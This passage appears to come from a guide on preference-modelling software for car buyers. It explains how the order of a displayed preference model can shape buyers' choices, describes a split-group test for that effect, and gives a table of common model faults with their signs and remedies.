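A preference induced by the display is likely to depend on the display's arbitrary details. In the six-choice example, the buyer's choices didn't show whether they preferred a low price to a high one. The program could show "medium, low, high" to a random half of such buyers and "medium, high, low" to the rest, then ask all of them to choose between a cheap and an expensive minivan. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second chose the cheap one, the order shown would have changed the choices of at least a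 fifth of the buyers. The test compares groups, so it can't show which buyers the display influenced.

No published study seems to have run either test on a displayed preference model. The two readings can also both be true, because a buyer could pick up a preference from the display and still approve of it after careful thought. If Slovic is right, some buyers had no earlier preference for the program to distort, and it makes more sense to ask whether the program influenced them fairly. A question mark between "low" and "high" would leave the buyer freer to decide than an arbitrary order that looks like a finding.

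### Finding the fault

When a model fails a test, the pattern of its errors can help identify the cause. It is best to rule out a lack of data first, because with only a few choices any pattern could be due to chance.

A mistaken edit can look like a later change of mind. Suppose a buyer edits the model to put price first, but several later choices contradict this. To help tell which happened, the program can repeat some questions from before the edit. If the answers are the same as before and also contradict the edit, the edit was probably wrong. If the earlier answers supported the edit and the new ones don't, the buyer has probably changed their mind.

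| Fault | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | The user clearly prefers one of two cars that have the same value for every attribute, or makes corrections that cancel each other out | Ask why, and add the attribute the user names |
| Wrong model type | Errors persist after many choices and follow a pattern, such as several small advantages outweighing the top attribute | Repeat the pattern with other cars, then try a richer model type and compare the two on fresh choices |
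| Too few choices | Models that fit equally well recommend different cars, or leaving out one choice reorders the list | Ask about pairs on which those models disagree, and mark the open parts of the display |
| Changed mind | The model fits recent choices but not early ones, or repeated answers all shift in the same direction | Ask the user, then give the old choices less weight or drop them |
| Over-trusted correction | After an edit, the model predicts fresh choices less well, mainly on pairs that the edit decides | Show the user the conflict, and then undo the edit or give it less weight |
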